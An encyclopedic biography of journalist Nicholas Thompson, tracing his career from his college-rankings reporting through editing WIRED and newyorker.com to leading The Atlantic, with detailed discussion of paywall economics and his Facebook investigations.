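# Nicholas Thompson: career from magazine editor to chief executive of The Atlantic

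## Early career and the move into technology journalism, 1997–2010

Nicholas Thompson (born 1975) is an American journalist and media executive. Since February 2021 he has been chief executive of The Atlantic, an American magazine that dates from 1857. Before that he worked for about two decades as an editor, and for much of that time his subject was technology. His posts run as follows:

- December 1997: associate producer at the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, for about an hour
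- Late 1990s: Penguin Computing, San Francisco
- 1999–2001: editor, Washington Monthly
- Early 2000s: senior editor, Legal Affairs; fellow, New America Foundation
- 2005–2010: senior editor, WIRED
- 2010–2012: senior editor, The New Yorker
- 2012–2017: editor, newyorker.com
- 2017–2021: editor-in-chief, WIRED
- February 2021 onwards: chief executive, The Atlantic

In his last move, to The Atlantic, Thompson changed occupations as well as employers. As an editor, he had decided which ideas to pursue, which writers to assign and when a draft was ready. As chief executive, he runs the company that funds this work. He oversees subscriptions, advertising, lawyers and engineers, but has no say over the articles. "I have no idea what we're gonna publish today," he told Parker Molloy in *Running on AI* (2025).

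Thompson has worked on paywalls as both an editor and an executive. A paywall makes some of a website's readers pay before they can read an article; a metered paywall lets each reader open a fixed number of articles free first. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, published in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, Thompson used some arithmetic to explain why magazines want paywalls. Suppose a long article draws 50,000 readers and the page carries four advertisements. A quarter of readers block them, so the average reader sees three. At $15 per thousand views, the article earns 50 × 3 × $15, or $2,250. At $2 a word, the rate he thought would attract the best writers in America, that pays for about 1,100 words and leaves nothing for the editor. Subscribers have to cover the rest. But a reader who stops at a paywall sees fewer advertisements, so the people who sell subscriptions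 and the people who sell advertising tend to want different settings.

### Stanford and the false starts

At Stanford, where he graduated in 1997, Thompson wrote opinion columns for the student daily and then started a paper, The Thinker, with a well-known campus conservative. Thompson, who was on the liberal side, found liberals to debate a proposition, and his partner found conservatives. Thompson also ran the business and sold advertising door to door. In a 2025 interview with the software company Zight, he recalled selling ads to the campus sweatshirt shop and a sperm bank. He called the paper a good model for The Atlantic, whose writers also disagree with one another. The Thinker gave him early experience of doing editorial and commercial work at once, though the importance of a student newspaper is easy to overstate.

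Thompson expected to become an environmental activist or go into politics, not journalism. He spent much of his final year pressing Stanford to sell its holdings in companies that did business in Burma, though he is no longer sure he was right. The campaign that mattered for his later work came in the autumn of 1996, when he was vice president of the student government, and targeted the annual college ranking in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. Thompson, a co-founder of the Forget U.S. News Coalition, told the Daily Bruin (1996) that the ranking was "arbitrary, bordering on irresponsible". The Harvard Crimson (1996) reported that the coalition's main demand was for the magazine to list its top schools alphabetically. Stanford had just slipped from fourth to sixth, and Thompson was glad to have interest from students at Yale and Princeton, then first and second, because a protest by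 Stanford and Harvard alone "might seem like sour grapes". Stanford Magazine's *Rankled by Rankings* (1997) reported that by the winter 16 student governments had urged their universities to stop sending data to U.S. News, and that the magazine's editors had agreed to meet him.

After graduating, Thompson unexpectedly got a job at *60 Minutes* through someone he met at a party, and he moved to New York. On his first morning, Phil Scheffler, a senior producer, asked what he had done in television. Thompson said he had done nothing, and Scheffler fired him within the hour. Thompson says he met the correspondent Steve Kroft in a lift some fifteen years later, and that Kroft remembered the episode and apologised (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Atlantic CEO Nick Thompson on how he learned to 'just keep moving forward'*). Kroft did not answer *Fortune*'s messages about it.

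Two weeks after the firing, Thompson was on his way to Africa to join a college friend. In Tangier, a man invited him home to play music, locked him in a room, proposed that he distribute drugs in the United States, and let him go after finding about $60. Thompson wrote about this and several months of travel in an essay, "Continental Drift", which the Washington Post ran in November 1998. He believes he sent the idea in unsolicited. The essay gave him published work to show editors when he was earning more from playing guitar on New York subway platforms (about $20 an hour) than from journalism.

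He then took a job at Penguin Computing, a San Francisco company that sold hardware for Linux, a free operating system. Thompson rarely says much about this job. He told Molloy only that he had tried working for "a technology company", and he told Zight that the Washington Monthly was his first job.

### Linux at the Washington Monthly

The Washington Monthly, a small political magazine, hired Thompson as an editor in 1999. He told Ferriss that it gave ambitious young people low pay and a lot of responsibility. It also let him write long articles, including one on Linux around 2000.

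In the article, Thompson took up a question that Bill Gates had put to hobbyist programmers in 1976: who can afford to do professional work for nothing? Thompson wrote that Linux programmers did it because they enjoyed the work, thought they were building something better than Microsoft's products, and above all wanted the respect of other programmers, who could see exactly who had written what. A licence nicknamed copyleft let anybody change the code and pass it on, but required them to pass on the same freedom with it, so nobody could make the code proprietary for profit.

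He then argued that open collaboration would spread because it works best when the labour is thinking rather than building, and faster computers and the internet were shifting more labour towards thinking. He imagined a doctor enlisting online volunteers to search for a drug, and he reported on a Harvard law project that was already drafting legal arguments in public. Some of his forecasts were rash, such as his prediction that everyone would probably have internet lines 500 times faster within three years. The article also listed Penguin Computing among its links without disclosing that he had worked there.

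In the piece, Thompson used the Monthly's own website as an example of how a business can give one thing away to sell another. The site posted some articles free in the hope that visitors would subscribe. The example bears on his later career because a metered paywall automates much the same exchange.

### The college rankings

His best-known article for the magazine, *Playing with Numbers* (September 2000), returned to the subject of his student campaign. It made several complaints about the U.S. News method, some supported by better evidence than others.

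Thompson's strongest criticism of the U.S. News college rankings concerned the weights used to combine measures such as admissions selectivity, reputation among other universities' leaders, graduation rates, spending and alumni giving into one score. He obtained a private review that the magazine had commissioned from the National Opinion Research Center in 1997, which found that the weights "lack any defensible empirical or theoretical basis". He also objected that the score didn't measure what students learned and that colleges were changing their behaviour to fit it. He cited research by James Monk and Ronald Ehrenberg, which found that if a college admitting 15 percent of applicants fell from fifth to tenth place, it would need to admit 17 percent the next year to fill its class. He was told that one West Coast college had raised the percentage of its alumni who gave money by reclassifying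 those who had given nothing for five years as dead.

Thompson's best-remembered accusation was that U.S. News had built its formula to put Harvard, Yale and Princeton on top. Mel Elfin, the editor who set up the system in the late 1980s, told him on the record that he had thrown out a first formula that ranked some other college first, though he could no longer recall which. The next statistician's version put Yale first, and Elfin kept it. Thompson's account of how the formula worked came from unnamed people at U.S. News, who said the magazine treated spending differently for national universities than for every other category of college. In the 1997 figures, Caltech spent $74,000 per student, Yale $45,000 and Harvard $43,000. Under the ordinary formula, Caltech would have had a 40 percent advantage over Yale on that measure. Under the special one, the $29,000 difference between Caltech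 and Yale counted for about as much as the $2,000 difference between Yale and Harvard. When a new team applied the ordinary formula to every college in 1999, Caltech came first. Thompson's sources described a bitter internal fight over whether to revise the method before publication, but Robert Morse, the statistician, and Peter Cary, the editor in charge, denied that any such discussion took place.

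Thompson told readers to check the small print if Caltech fell in the next list. Within weeks, Caltech fell to fourth and Princeton rose from fourth to first. His follow-up in Slate on 15 September 2000, reprinted in the blog post *Cooking the books* (2007), traced the change to two adjustments that U.S. News had disclosed. One scaled research spending by the ratio of undergraduates to graduate students. The other applied a logarithm to all spending, so each additional dollar earned a college less credit. The successful prediction is good evidence that the choice of formula decided who came first, but weaker evidence of why the editors chose that formula. Thompson conceded that nobody could say which year's method was better.

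Later summaries of his career credit the article with exposing "fraud", a word it does not use. Thompson wrote that "the books were cooked to begin with", by which he meant that editors had picked a method for the answer it gave. He did not accuse them of inventing data, and Elfin defended the practice openly, comparing the rejected formula to one that names a .220 hitter as baseball's most valuable player. Thompson drew on his memories of Stanford, including an evening he spent soliciting alumni for donations, but did not mention the national campaign he had organised against the same rankings four years earlier. The omission does not weaken the commissioned review or Elfin's own words, but readers weighing the anonymous testimony would have wanted to know about the campaign.

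U.S. News kept its rankings, and Princeton led again in 2001. Amy Graham, who had run the rankings for 18 months in the late 1990s, had declined to speak to Thompson, but by then she was criticising them under her own name. She co-wrote an article for the Monthly and told the Associated Press, in *New college ranking puts Princeton ahead of Harvard and Yale* (2001), that some of the criteria were "just measuring the wrong thing". Cary replied that U.S. News had looked for ways to measure learning but had not yet found one that worked. In 2005 the Monthly published its own college guide, which became an annual. In *The Washington Monthly College Rankings*, the Monthly's editor, Paul Glastris, traces the guide's origins to the same private review and calls Thompson's article a "pioneering takedown". He is not a neutral judge, since his magazine's guide competes with the U.S. News rankings.

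### From Legal Affairs to WIRED

Thompson left the Monthly after two years, reported from Africa again as a freelancer, and became a senior editor at Legal Affairs. During a fellowship at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, he wrote about Linux again in an article for The American Prospect. By 2005 he was about to start law school at New York University, but he instead accepted an offer to become a senior editor at WIRED, the San Francisco technology magazine.

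Thompson attributes his career in journalism to "happenstance". The alternatives he listed for Molloy were musician, political speechwriter, employee of an environmental group, lawyer and economist. He reached WIRED through a friend, the journalist Brendan Koerner, whose book review he had taken trouble over at the Monthly. Koerner later recommended him to New America, then to a book editor, and finally to WIRED. Two articles on Linux and a stint at a Linux company must have made Thompson a more plausible candidate, but he credited Koerner's recommendation when he told Zight the story. He was telling it as advice to young people about treating colleagues well, so he may have overstated the friendship's role. He told Ferriss that he felt confident about journalism as a career only at about 29, when WIRED had hired him and he found that he was good at editing stories.

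He edited features there, the long narrative articles. A features editor looks for ideas, or chooses among those that writers send in, and argues for them inside the magazine. Once the magazine has assigned a story, the editor works through drafts with the writer, pointing out problems such as a wrong assumption or a character who appears too late. The story then goes to copy editors, fact-checkers and lawyers.

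At WIRED, editor-in-chief Chris Anderson had the whole staff grade every pitch from 1 to 6. They then discussed the ideas by score at a meeting, with each score's standard deviation included. Anderson wanted to avoid long discussions of ideas that nearly everyone disliked. He still made the decisions alone, and Thompson described the system as "a false democracy under a dictatorship". Thompson also found it demoralising, and dropped the scores when he later ran the magazine.

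"The Great Escape", by Joshuah Bearman, scored badly under this system. It told how the CIA officer Tony Mendez smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran in 1980 by passing them off as a film crew. Thompson and Bearman chose it from several ideas Bearman had emailed. Thompson expected a poor grade because the story was decades old and had little to do with the technology business, and he remembers a score of two point something. But Bearman had access to Mendez that nobody else had, and a reader could picture every scene. Bob Cohn, the executive editor, said it wasn't a WIRED story but that they should do it anyway. It ran in 2007 and became a basis for Ben Affleck's *Argo*, which won the Academy Award for best picture. Bearman and Mendez had agreed beforehand to negotiate together, so a studio could not easily buy Mendez's story and leave Bearman out.

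In 2009, Thompson took part in the WIRED story "Vanish", for which the writer Evan Ratliff tried to disappear for a month. Ratliff wanted to learn how hard it had become to drop out of sight when so much of a person's life leaves a digital record. WIRED invited its readers to hunt for him and offered whoever found him $5,000 and a photograph in the magazine. Thompson released information about Ratliff a little at a time, which gave the hunters a trail to follow and let him control how difficult the hunt was. They caught Ratliff in New Orleans before the month was out. Ratliff and Thompson later co-founded a digital magazine, The Atavist.

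Thompson also finished his first book while working at WIRED. *The Hawk and the Dove* (2009) is a history of the Cold War told through the diplomat George Kennan and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, Thompson's grandfather. His second book, *The Running Ground* (2025), is a memoir about running and his father. He used AI to check passages against his father's diaries, but not to write any of the book's sentences.

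## Editing newyorker.com and WIRED, 2010–2021

The New Yorker turned Thompson down the first time he interviewed there. A drunken assistant told him he had come close, so a few months later he went back to David Remnick, the magazine's editor, and asked again. Thompson told Molloy that Remnick considered him too scattered. Thompson wanted to go on television and was starting a company, and Remnick needed somebody who would only edit, for the rest of his career. Thompson agreed and wrote a long memo to convince Remnick that he meant it.

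He joined in 2010 as a features editor. According to Digiday's *The New Yorker’s Nicholas Thompson*, he worked with eight writers who produced four or five long reported pieces a year. He says he never pitched an article of his own or proposed doing anything else. Then Remnick suggested that he run the iPad app. He went on to take over the iPhone project and, in 2012, the website. Thompson enjoys the irony that Remnick, who had made him promise to sit still, put him on the path to becoming a chief executive. He is the only source for the conversation, and he was promoting a memoir that includes it. The promise also became less strict over time. He went ahead with the company, and in 2014 he wrote for the magazine about his friendship with Stalin's daughter.

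### The newyorker.com redesign and paywall

The website Thompson took over was largely a digital copy of the print magazine, and nonsubscribers could not open most of it. Whiteside writes in *How The New Yorker turned the page on digital* that 60 to 70 percent of articles were paid when the system began in 2001, and that staff usually chose which ones to leave free. A small blue lock marked the rest. Remnick called the system "this kind of awkward, the best we could do, kind of paywall" (The New York Times, quoted in Poynter, 2014). Much of the magazine's best work was locked, and there was little point in promoting articles that most people could not read.

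Thompson began by publishing more. He hired writers for the site, pressed the magazine's staff writers to blog, and settled on about 15 pieces a day. Up to ten people might read a print article before publication. The site published too quickly for that, so web editors worked by phone and quick emails. One morning in September 2016, for example, Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate for president, asked on live television what Aleppo was. Remnick emailed Thompson at 8:17 that morning to propose a piece, and 1,000 words were online by lunch (Poynter, 2017).

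The redesigned site opened on 21 July 2014. Through the summer and into the autumn, everything new was free, along with articles going back to 2007. In November a metered paywall replaced the blue locks. Each visitor could then read any six articles a month, and a short joke counted the same as a long profile. Subscription Insider's *What The New Yorker Is Doing Right* reports that Thompson said he and his colleagues chose six based on reader data, economics and gut feeling.

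Readership rose only modestly during the free months. "What's weird is we launched the paywall, and then there was a massive increase," Thompson said in Nieman Lab's *After the archive came down* (2015). Monica Ray, who ran consumer marketing at Condé Nast, the magazine's owner, credited audience research and the new freedom to promote any story. That freedom plausibly explains growth compared with the period when some stories were locked, but not why the increase came after the paywall, since every story had been just as easy to promote during the summer. Thompson later said that no single factor accounted for the growth.

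The most quoted figure for this paywall is an 85 percent rise in new subscriptions from January 2014, under the old locks, to January 2015, the meter's third month. It compares new sales in single months, not total subscribers. The number of visitors rose 30 percent over the same interval. The improvement lasted. In November 2015 the magazine announced that subscriptions to the website were 61 percent higher than in 2014 and traffic was 25 percent higher, according to Poynter (2015).

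The claim that readership rose sevenfold under Thompson needs some caution. MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Taps 'Wired' EIC Nicholas Thompson As CEO* gives the increase as "almost sevenfold", while MediaPost's *Thompson Returns To 'Wired' As EIC* gives it as "nearly eight-fold". Poynter's figures are consistent with either, with monthly visitors rising 7.6 times, from about 4 million in 2012 to 30.3 million in November 2016. But there was a presidential election that month, and traffic was 155 percent higher than in the previous November. November 2015 therefore had about 12 million visitors, three times the 2012 level. The site kept a good part of the election-year gain after Thompson left, with 22.5 million visitors in September 2018 (Poynter, 2018).

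Much of the earlier growth came before the metered paywall. Nieman Lab's profile of the magazine says traffic rose from 3 million to 10 million monthly visitors by the middle of 2014, after the magazine began expanding its web staff in late 2011. These counts may not all use the same method, but they suggest that publishing more increased the audience at least as much as the paywall did. The paywall's clearer effect was to turn readers into subscribers.

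The election also helped The New Yorker sell subscriptions. The magazine sold 75,000 in November 2016, a record and 469 percent more than a year earlier, and 100,000 in January 2017, according to Digiday's *How The New Yorker is capitalizing on its Trump bump*.

Many of the staff had assumed that long features would sell subscriptions, but Thompson learned that quick web pieces on news, culture and humour did so as well. People who received the newsletters were the most likely to subscribe, and people who recognised a writer's byline were more likely to subscribe than those who didn't. He described the task as getting someone who reads two stories to read four, and then six. He later used these methods at WIRED and The Atlantic. In December 2020, when The Atlantic announced that it had hired him, he told The New York Times that his proudest achievement at The New Yorker was "helping to set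 up a pay wall" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2020).

### The Atavist

Thompson founded The Atavist, the company that had worried Remnick, with Jefferson Rabb and Evan Ratliff, the writer who had tried to vanish for WIRED. It published a magazine of long-form journalism and sold the software behind it. With the free version, users could make a home page and build stories that combined text with other media. Paying users could put up a paywall, collect subscriptions or sell single stories, according to the Wall Street Journal account in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2018).

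The usual founding date is 2011, which Automattic (2018) gave when it bought the company, but work had started earlier. Ratliff was showing people the first pieces of the platform in about 2010, and Remnick was already complaining about the company when he hired Thompson that year. The founders probably began in 2010 and launched in 2011.

Automattic, which owns the web-publishing service WordPress.com, announced its purchase of The Atavist on 21 June 2018 without disclosing a price. Rabb, by then The Atavist's chief executive, and Seyward Darby, the magazine's editor, moved to Automattic, and the magazine continued. The Atavist's software had more than 200,000 users, but Good e-Reader reported that only a small percentage paid for it.

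### Taking over WIRED

On 3 January 2017, Condé Nast, which owned both The New Yorker and WIRED, named Thompson editor-in-chief of WIRED. He replaced Scott Dadich, who had run the magazine since 2012 and was leaving to start a strategy and design firm. The change came during another reorganisation at Condé Nast, according to a report relayed in *Dadich out as editor of Wired, replaced by Thompson* (Roush, 2017).

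One of Thompson's first acts was to invite WIRED's founders and Chris Anderson, his old boss there, to dinner in Oakland. The founders had started the magazine in 1993 to cover what Thompson called "a bunch of nerds on the outside", who had since come to dominate the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor, kept telling Thompson to push the magazine off a cliff, meaning he should make it strange rather than slightly better than its rivals. Thompson admitted in CJR's *Q&A* (2017) that he didn't yet know how to do that.

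His first changes were modest. He ended jump pages, which continue an article at the back of the magazine, because readers might stop reading rather than turn to them. He also got rid of tiny type and the editor's note, and put writers' names back on the index pages. He wanted more big and possibly crazy ideas, as in Anderson's time. He meant to keep the founders' belief that technology improves life, but found it hard to be optimistic about technology companies after the 2016 election. He also rejected technology writers' habit of investing in the industry they covered.

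Thompson told CJR that the most important lesson he learned at newyorker.com was the value of "aligning your business model with your editorial model". Most websites earn money from clicks, and some ways of getting clicks are bad. The New Yorker earned money from people who finished a story, read several more that month and decided to subscribe. He said the things an editor does to win subscriptions are "basically" all good. The magazine's record sales after the election complicate this a little, since a political shock can sell subscriptions too.

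That argument led to a paywall at WIRED. Thompson thought it would make money and said "you need to hedge against the future", as quoted in MediaPost's *'Wired' To Erect Paywall In 2018*. The paywall went up on 1 February 2018 and let visitors read four articles a month and the beginning of a fifth. A subscription cost $20 a year, with the first three months free, and removed the advertisements, according to Roush (2018), in *Wired’s paywall has begun*. WIRED added new sections at the same time and said it was doubling its investment in long digital features.

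Sources disagree about what the paywall achieved. MediaPost's report on Thompson's move to The Atlantic credits him with a rise of roughly 300 percent in digital subscriptions "under his leadership", which sounds like growth in the total over four years. Thompson's own narrower claim, written a year after the launch and quoted in MediaPost's *'Wired' Editor Reflects On Paywall's Status*, is the better one to use. He wrote that WIRED gained nearly 300 percent more *new* digital subscribers in the paywall's first year than in the year before.

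The percentage means that WIRED signed up almost four times as many people as in a year when its website had no paywall. It doesn't show how many people that was, and the introductory price was very low. Thompson wrote that he didn't know whether these subscribers would renew, whether they would ever pay more, or whether the next group would be as easy to find. Media Voices noted that Condé Nast was encouraged enough to plan paywalls for all its publications by the end of 2019.

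### The Facebook investigations

Thompson kept reporting while he ran WIRED. One of his last stories there, in November 2020, was about a dead hiker nobody could identify, and it spread widely online. His most consequential reporting was two cover stories about Facebook, written with Fred Vogelstein.

Thompson had started out fairly hopeful about Facebook. In March 2017 he told CJR that its news algorithm was biased towards "humor, outrage, and celebrities", but that better measures of engagement would help both journalism and Facebook's profits. He added that he might be wrong. By the time the first article came out, he was telling CBS News, in *Wired goes inside the "hardest two years" for Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg*, that Facebook's economic incentives "aligned with not doing a whole lot about it".

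That article, "Inside the Two Years that Shook Facebook—and the World", appeared on 12 February 2018 and ran to 11,000 words. Thompson and Vogelstein had interviewed 51 current and former Facebook employees. According to Newser, one asked for their phones to be off so that Facebook couldn't detect that the devices were close together.

The article began with Trending Topics, a Facebook feature that contract workers helped to run. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported that former workers claimed they had suppressed conservative news. Facebook then became wary of anything that might look like bias against conservatives, just as false stories were spreading before the election. Thompson and Vogelstein also described how slow Facebook was to see that Russian operatives were using its advertising system. Alex Stamos, a security official, wanted to publish a detailed report on Russian interference in April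 2017, but policy and communications staff held him back, and the published version did not mention Russia. Facebook disclosed about $100,000 of Russian-bought advertisements that September. In November it told congressional investigators that more than 100 million users had seen them.

Axios' *Murdoch threats pushed Zuckerberg to reexamine news business* (2018) identified a 2016 confrontation as new information. Rupert Murdoch and Robert Thomson, the chief executive of Murdoch's News Corp, warned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that they would criticise Facebook more in public unless it treated news companies better. Soon afterwards, Zuckerberg began pressing his staff to improve relations with publishers. He had some reason to take the threat seriously. TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Is ‘Worried’ About Fake News* relates Facebook's account that in 2007, when 49 state attorneys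 general were scrutinising the company over the safety of young users, an internal investigation traced many of the complaints to fakes sent by people at Myspace, then a News Corp company. News Corp declined to comment on the WIRED article.

Thompson and Vogelstein wrote that Zuckerberg "truly cares that his company fix the problems swirling around it", and Thompson said in Marketplace's *Getting Facebook out of controversy* (2018) that there had been "a real shift" in how Zuckerberg saw Facebook's responsibilities. In *Facebook Eviscerated Over Spread of Fake News*, Lashinsky (2018) called the article a "gem" and a "brutal evisceration", and disclosed that Vogelstein was a friend. He also noted that it counted towards the four free articles allowed by WIRED's new paywall.

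The second article, "15 Months of Fresh Hell Inside Facebook", was published in April 2019. It drew on accounts from 65 current and former employees and was harsher than the first. Boing Boing's *Facebook's '15 months of Fresh Hell' detailed deliciously by WIRED* (2019) quotes a statement from the article's writers describing a company "trapped by its own pathologies" and "the inexorable logic of its own recipe for success".

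It covered Facebook's plan to favour trustworthy news. To decide what counted as news, engineers reused an old classification that covered "politics, crime, or tragedy", which put science, health and sports at a disadvantage. Some senior people didn't know this. It also recounted the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. Facebook learned that The New York Times and The Guardian were about to publish the story, and announced the night before that it was suspending the firm. This angered reporters and gained Facebook little. Facebook's leaders then said almost nothing for five days, which Sheryl Sandberg, the second-in-command, now called a mistake.

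WIRED had put a picture of a bruised Zuckerberg on its cover for the first article. The following month, its traffic from Facebook fell by 90 percent in one day and stayed at that level for four weeks. Facebook eventually explained that its system had misclassified a liquor company's advertisement, aimed at WIRED readers, as "engagement bait", a post designed to provoke clicks and comments. The traffic returned once Facebook corrected the error. Gruber (2019) asked whether anyone believed the drop was a coincidence but offered no evidence of retaliation, and a classification error fits WIRED's account of a company that did not fully understand its own systems. Whatever the cause, the drop was a good reason for the hedge Thompson had described when he announced the paywall.

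In GZERO Media's *Nick Thompson* (2021), Thompson rejected a comparison between Facebook and tobacco companies. He still thought Facebook's leaders had "just created something they couldn't control."

### "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All"

In October 2018, Thompson and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published an essay in WIRED on artificial intelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China. The term "AI cold war" seems to come from that essay.

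Thompson and Bremmer started from China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030. They accepted that there was cause for concern, because the Chinese state was already using AI to strengthen authoritarian rule. They then described the American reaction, which included a warning about AI by Henry Kissinger in The Atlantic, a White House summit and, by mid-2018, talk of a new arms race that was "pervasive in the US media". They thought that treating AI as a cold war would be dangerous for the United States itself. They wanted the two countries to cooperate on technology and encourage global standards for privacy and the ethical use of AI.

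The last step is the weakest, because a government that uses AI to watch its citizens has little reason to accept strict privacy rules, and the article's own account of China makes such an agreement look unlikely.

Most published objections concern the idea of an AI cold war rather than the essay's advice. Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, granted that some of the security concerns were genuine but found no good evidence for such an extreme division of the world into two camps. They also pointed out that large technology companies could use the idea to lobby against regulation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, reports critics' complaints that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and undermines cooperation on research and regulation. Thompson and Bremmer wanted that cooperation too, and the fairest criticism of them is that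 they gave a memorable name to the attitude they were warning against.

Much of the rivalry that Thompson and Bremmer feared in 2018 had arrived by 2026. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, and in July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan titled "Winning the AI Race". But the United States has since loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that the two countries are really racing. It also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted, which is close to what Thompson and Bremmer feared.

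## Making The Atlantic profitable, 2021–2026

On 3 December 2020, The Atlantic announced that Thompson, then the editor of WIRED, would be its next chief executive. The job had been open since 2019, when the magazine's president, Bob Cohn, left. Cohn had once been Thompson's executive editor at WIRED. The company reportedly spoke to more than 100 candidates, according to Axios' *Wired's Nicholas Thompson named CEO of The Atlantic*, and used two search firms, according to The Hill's *Wired editor-in-chief named CEO of The Atlantic* (2020).

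Thompson puts the company's losses at the time at $20–30 million a year. In June 2021 he showed the staff slides with a loss of more than $20 million for 2020 and a forecast loss of another $10 million for 2021, according to NBC News' *The Atlantic thrived through Trump and the pandemic. The future is harder*. The magazine had made a profit of $10 million in 2017, the year Laurene Powell Jobs, the philanthropist and widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, bought a majority stake from David Bradley. She then paid for about 100 new staff, expecting losses at first and growth later. The pandemic hurt live events and advertising, and in May 2020 the company laid off 68 people, 17 percent of its workforce.

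Thompson explained why he took the job in a January 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine*, after five years in which the job had gone well. He cited the economists' idea of comparative advantage, which he took to mean that people should do the work where they have the biggest edge over their peers, even if they are better at something else. He thought he was a pretty good writer and editor, but many people at The New Yorker wrote better than he did. Fewer of them could work out a business model for serious journalism, and he had already helped put up two paywalls. He also admired The Atlantic's journalism, having competed with it on Covid stories, and thought nobody could have fixed the company if the journalism had been bad. He gave a simpler reason for being comfortable with the move in *Atlantic CEO Nicholas Thompson on paywalls, print and the pursuit of profit* (Turvill,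 2022): "I like being the final decision maker."

### Church and state

Thompson doesn't make the final decision about articles. He and Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief, each report to the board, which Powell Jobs chairs. Publishers call this separation of editorial and business "church and state". Thompson told Molloy that Goldberg never has to worry about being asked for a story that flatters a business partner. The magazine's journalists have used that freedom to attack Thompson's deal with OpenAI.

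The arrangement was under some strain in March 2025, when Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, accidentally added Goldberg to a Signal group chat where senior officials were discussing military strikes in Yemen. In Masters of Scale's *From Signalgate to wild tariff swings*, Thompson said he knew something big was coming because the communications staff, who report to the business side, had to prepare for it. He phoned Goldberg to say he didn't want to know what the story was, but wanted him to publish it. Thompson read it shortly before it went online.

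At WIRED, Thompson could shape the journalism to suit the paywall. He expected to do something similar at The Atlantic by finding the perfect business model and working with the editors on articles to support it. He told Media Voices (2024) that it took him a while to see that he had this backwards. The editors choose what to publish, and he builds the best business he can around it. The separation is not complete, however. Thompson suggested ways to find readers for the Signal story, and Tani (2026) reported in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that Thompson's podcast on AI had caused friction at the magazine.

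### What earned little

At first, Thompson expected much of the recovery to come from a third source of income besides advertising and subscriptions, but he never found a large one.

Thompson was surprised to learn that readers could not easily get at The Atlantic's archive, which goes back to 1857. Digitising it cost about $2 million, and he hoped it would bring in visitors from Google, as old articles had at The New Yorker. He is glad the company did it, but the archive does not earn millions. He also tried to copy WIRED's business of reviewing gadgets and taking a commission when readers bought them. The Atlantic did this with books and made about $7,000 a year. He told Tobitt (2024), in *What’s next for The Atlantic after reaching profitability and 1m subscribers*, that books are cheap, so the commissions are small, and that readers don't think of The Atlantic as a shopping guide. Selling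 film and television rights went better but depended on occasional hits.

Subscriptions had also stopped growing. From March 2020 to January 2021 the magazine signed up about 30,000 people a month. Sign-ups peaked at 61,000 in September 2020, the month Goldberg reported that Donald Trump had called soldiers killed in action "losers" and "suckers", which Trump denied. From February 2021, Thompson's first month, sign-ups were about 10,000 a month. The Atlantic then had about 750,000 subscribers and kept 75 to 80 percent of them each year, so between 12,500 and 15,600 were leaving every month, more than were joining.

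In the 2026 interview, Thompson agreed that subscriptions had fallen in his second year and said he had been "terrified". He wondered whether he should have stayed a journalist. Published figures suggest the worst period for subscriptions came earlier. NBC News reported a slight decline by June 2021, while *How The Atlantic won ‘tortoise and hare’ race versus digital news start-ups* (Tobitt, 2026) reports 5.4 percent growth for 2022. The total may have dipped during 2022 but seems to have ended the year higher.

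### Prices, marketing and the paywall

The turnaround came from many small changes to how The Atlantic found subscribers and what it asked them to pay. Thompson says he got the method from covering Amazon, which tests every variable and keeps any change that does even 1 percent better. He thinks The Atlantic ran about 230 tests in 2025, most involving the paywall. That was well after the turnaround, whose first signs appeared in the summer of 2023.

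The company pays to promote its stories on platforms such as Facebook, and has to calculate how much it can afford to spend to gain one subscriber. It also experimented with prices. A digital subscription cost about $50 a year when the paywall began, $60 by 2022, and $80 after an increase in 2023, according to Tobitt's interview and Managerial Econ's *Pricing the Atlantic* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Thompson said that the cancellation rate stayed "pretty consistent".

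The Atlantic introduced a 30-day trial in 2021 to restart growth (Gupta, 2025, *How The Atlantic keeps subscribers*). Thompson expected people who kept their subscriptions after a trial to be at least as loyal as other subscribers, because they had chosen the magazine twice, but a test showed that after a year they were 7 or 8 percent more likely to leave.

The paywall was a harder problem. Ideally, a publisher would block only the visitors who are willing to pay. It can't know who they are, so it estimates each visitor's propensity to subscribe, meaning how likely that person is to pay if blocked. The Atlantic bases its estimate on the story, where the visitor came from and anything else it knows about them.

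The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 visitors come from the magazine's newsletters and another 10,000 from a search engine. A subscription costs $80. If the paywall blocks both groups, 1 percent of the newsletter visitors subscribe, but only 0.01 percent of the search visitors do. Each group brings in $200 of advertising revenue if it can read for free.

| Group | Income if blocked | Income if free | Better choice |
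|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 newsletter visits | 100 × $80 = $8,000 | $200 | Block |
| 10,000 search visits | 1 × $80 = $80 | $200 | Let in |

Treating the groups differently earns $8,200. The break-even point is 2.5 subscribers per 10,000 visits, because 2.5 × $80 is $200. Letting the newsletter readers in free would cost $7,800, while blocking the search readers would cost only $120, so a publisher that isn't sure about a visitor has good reason to block.

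Renewals strengthen the case for blocking. Gupta reports that The Atlantic keeps more than 70 percent of its subscribers. If 70 percent renew each year at the same price, a subscriber eventually pays an average of $80 ÷ 0.3, or about $267, so the single subscriber from search would be worth more than the $200 in advertising. But the example leaves out free readers who come back and subscribe later.

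This may help to explain a finding by The Atlantic's data scientist. Mariah Craddick, who runs product strategy there, told News Machines that a hard paywall, which lets almost nobody read for free, had beaten every variation the company tried, and that the data scientist kept telling her it would always win.

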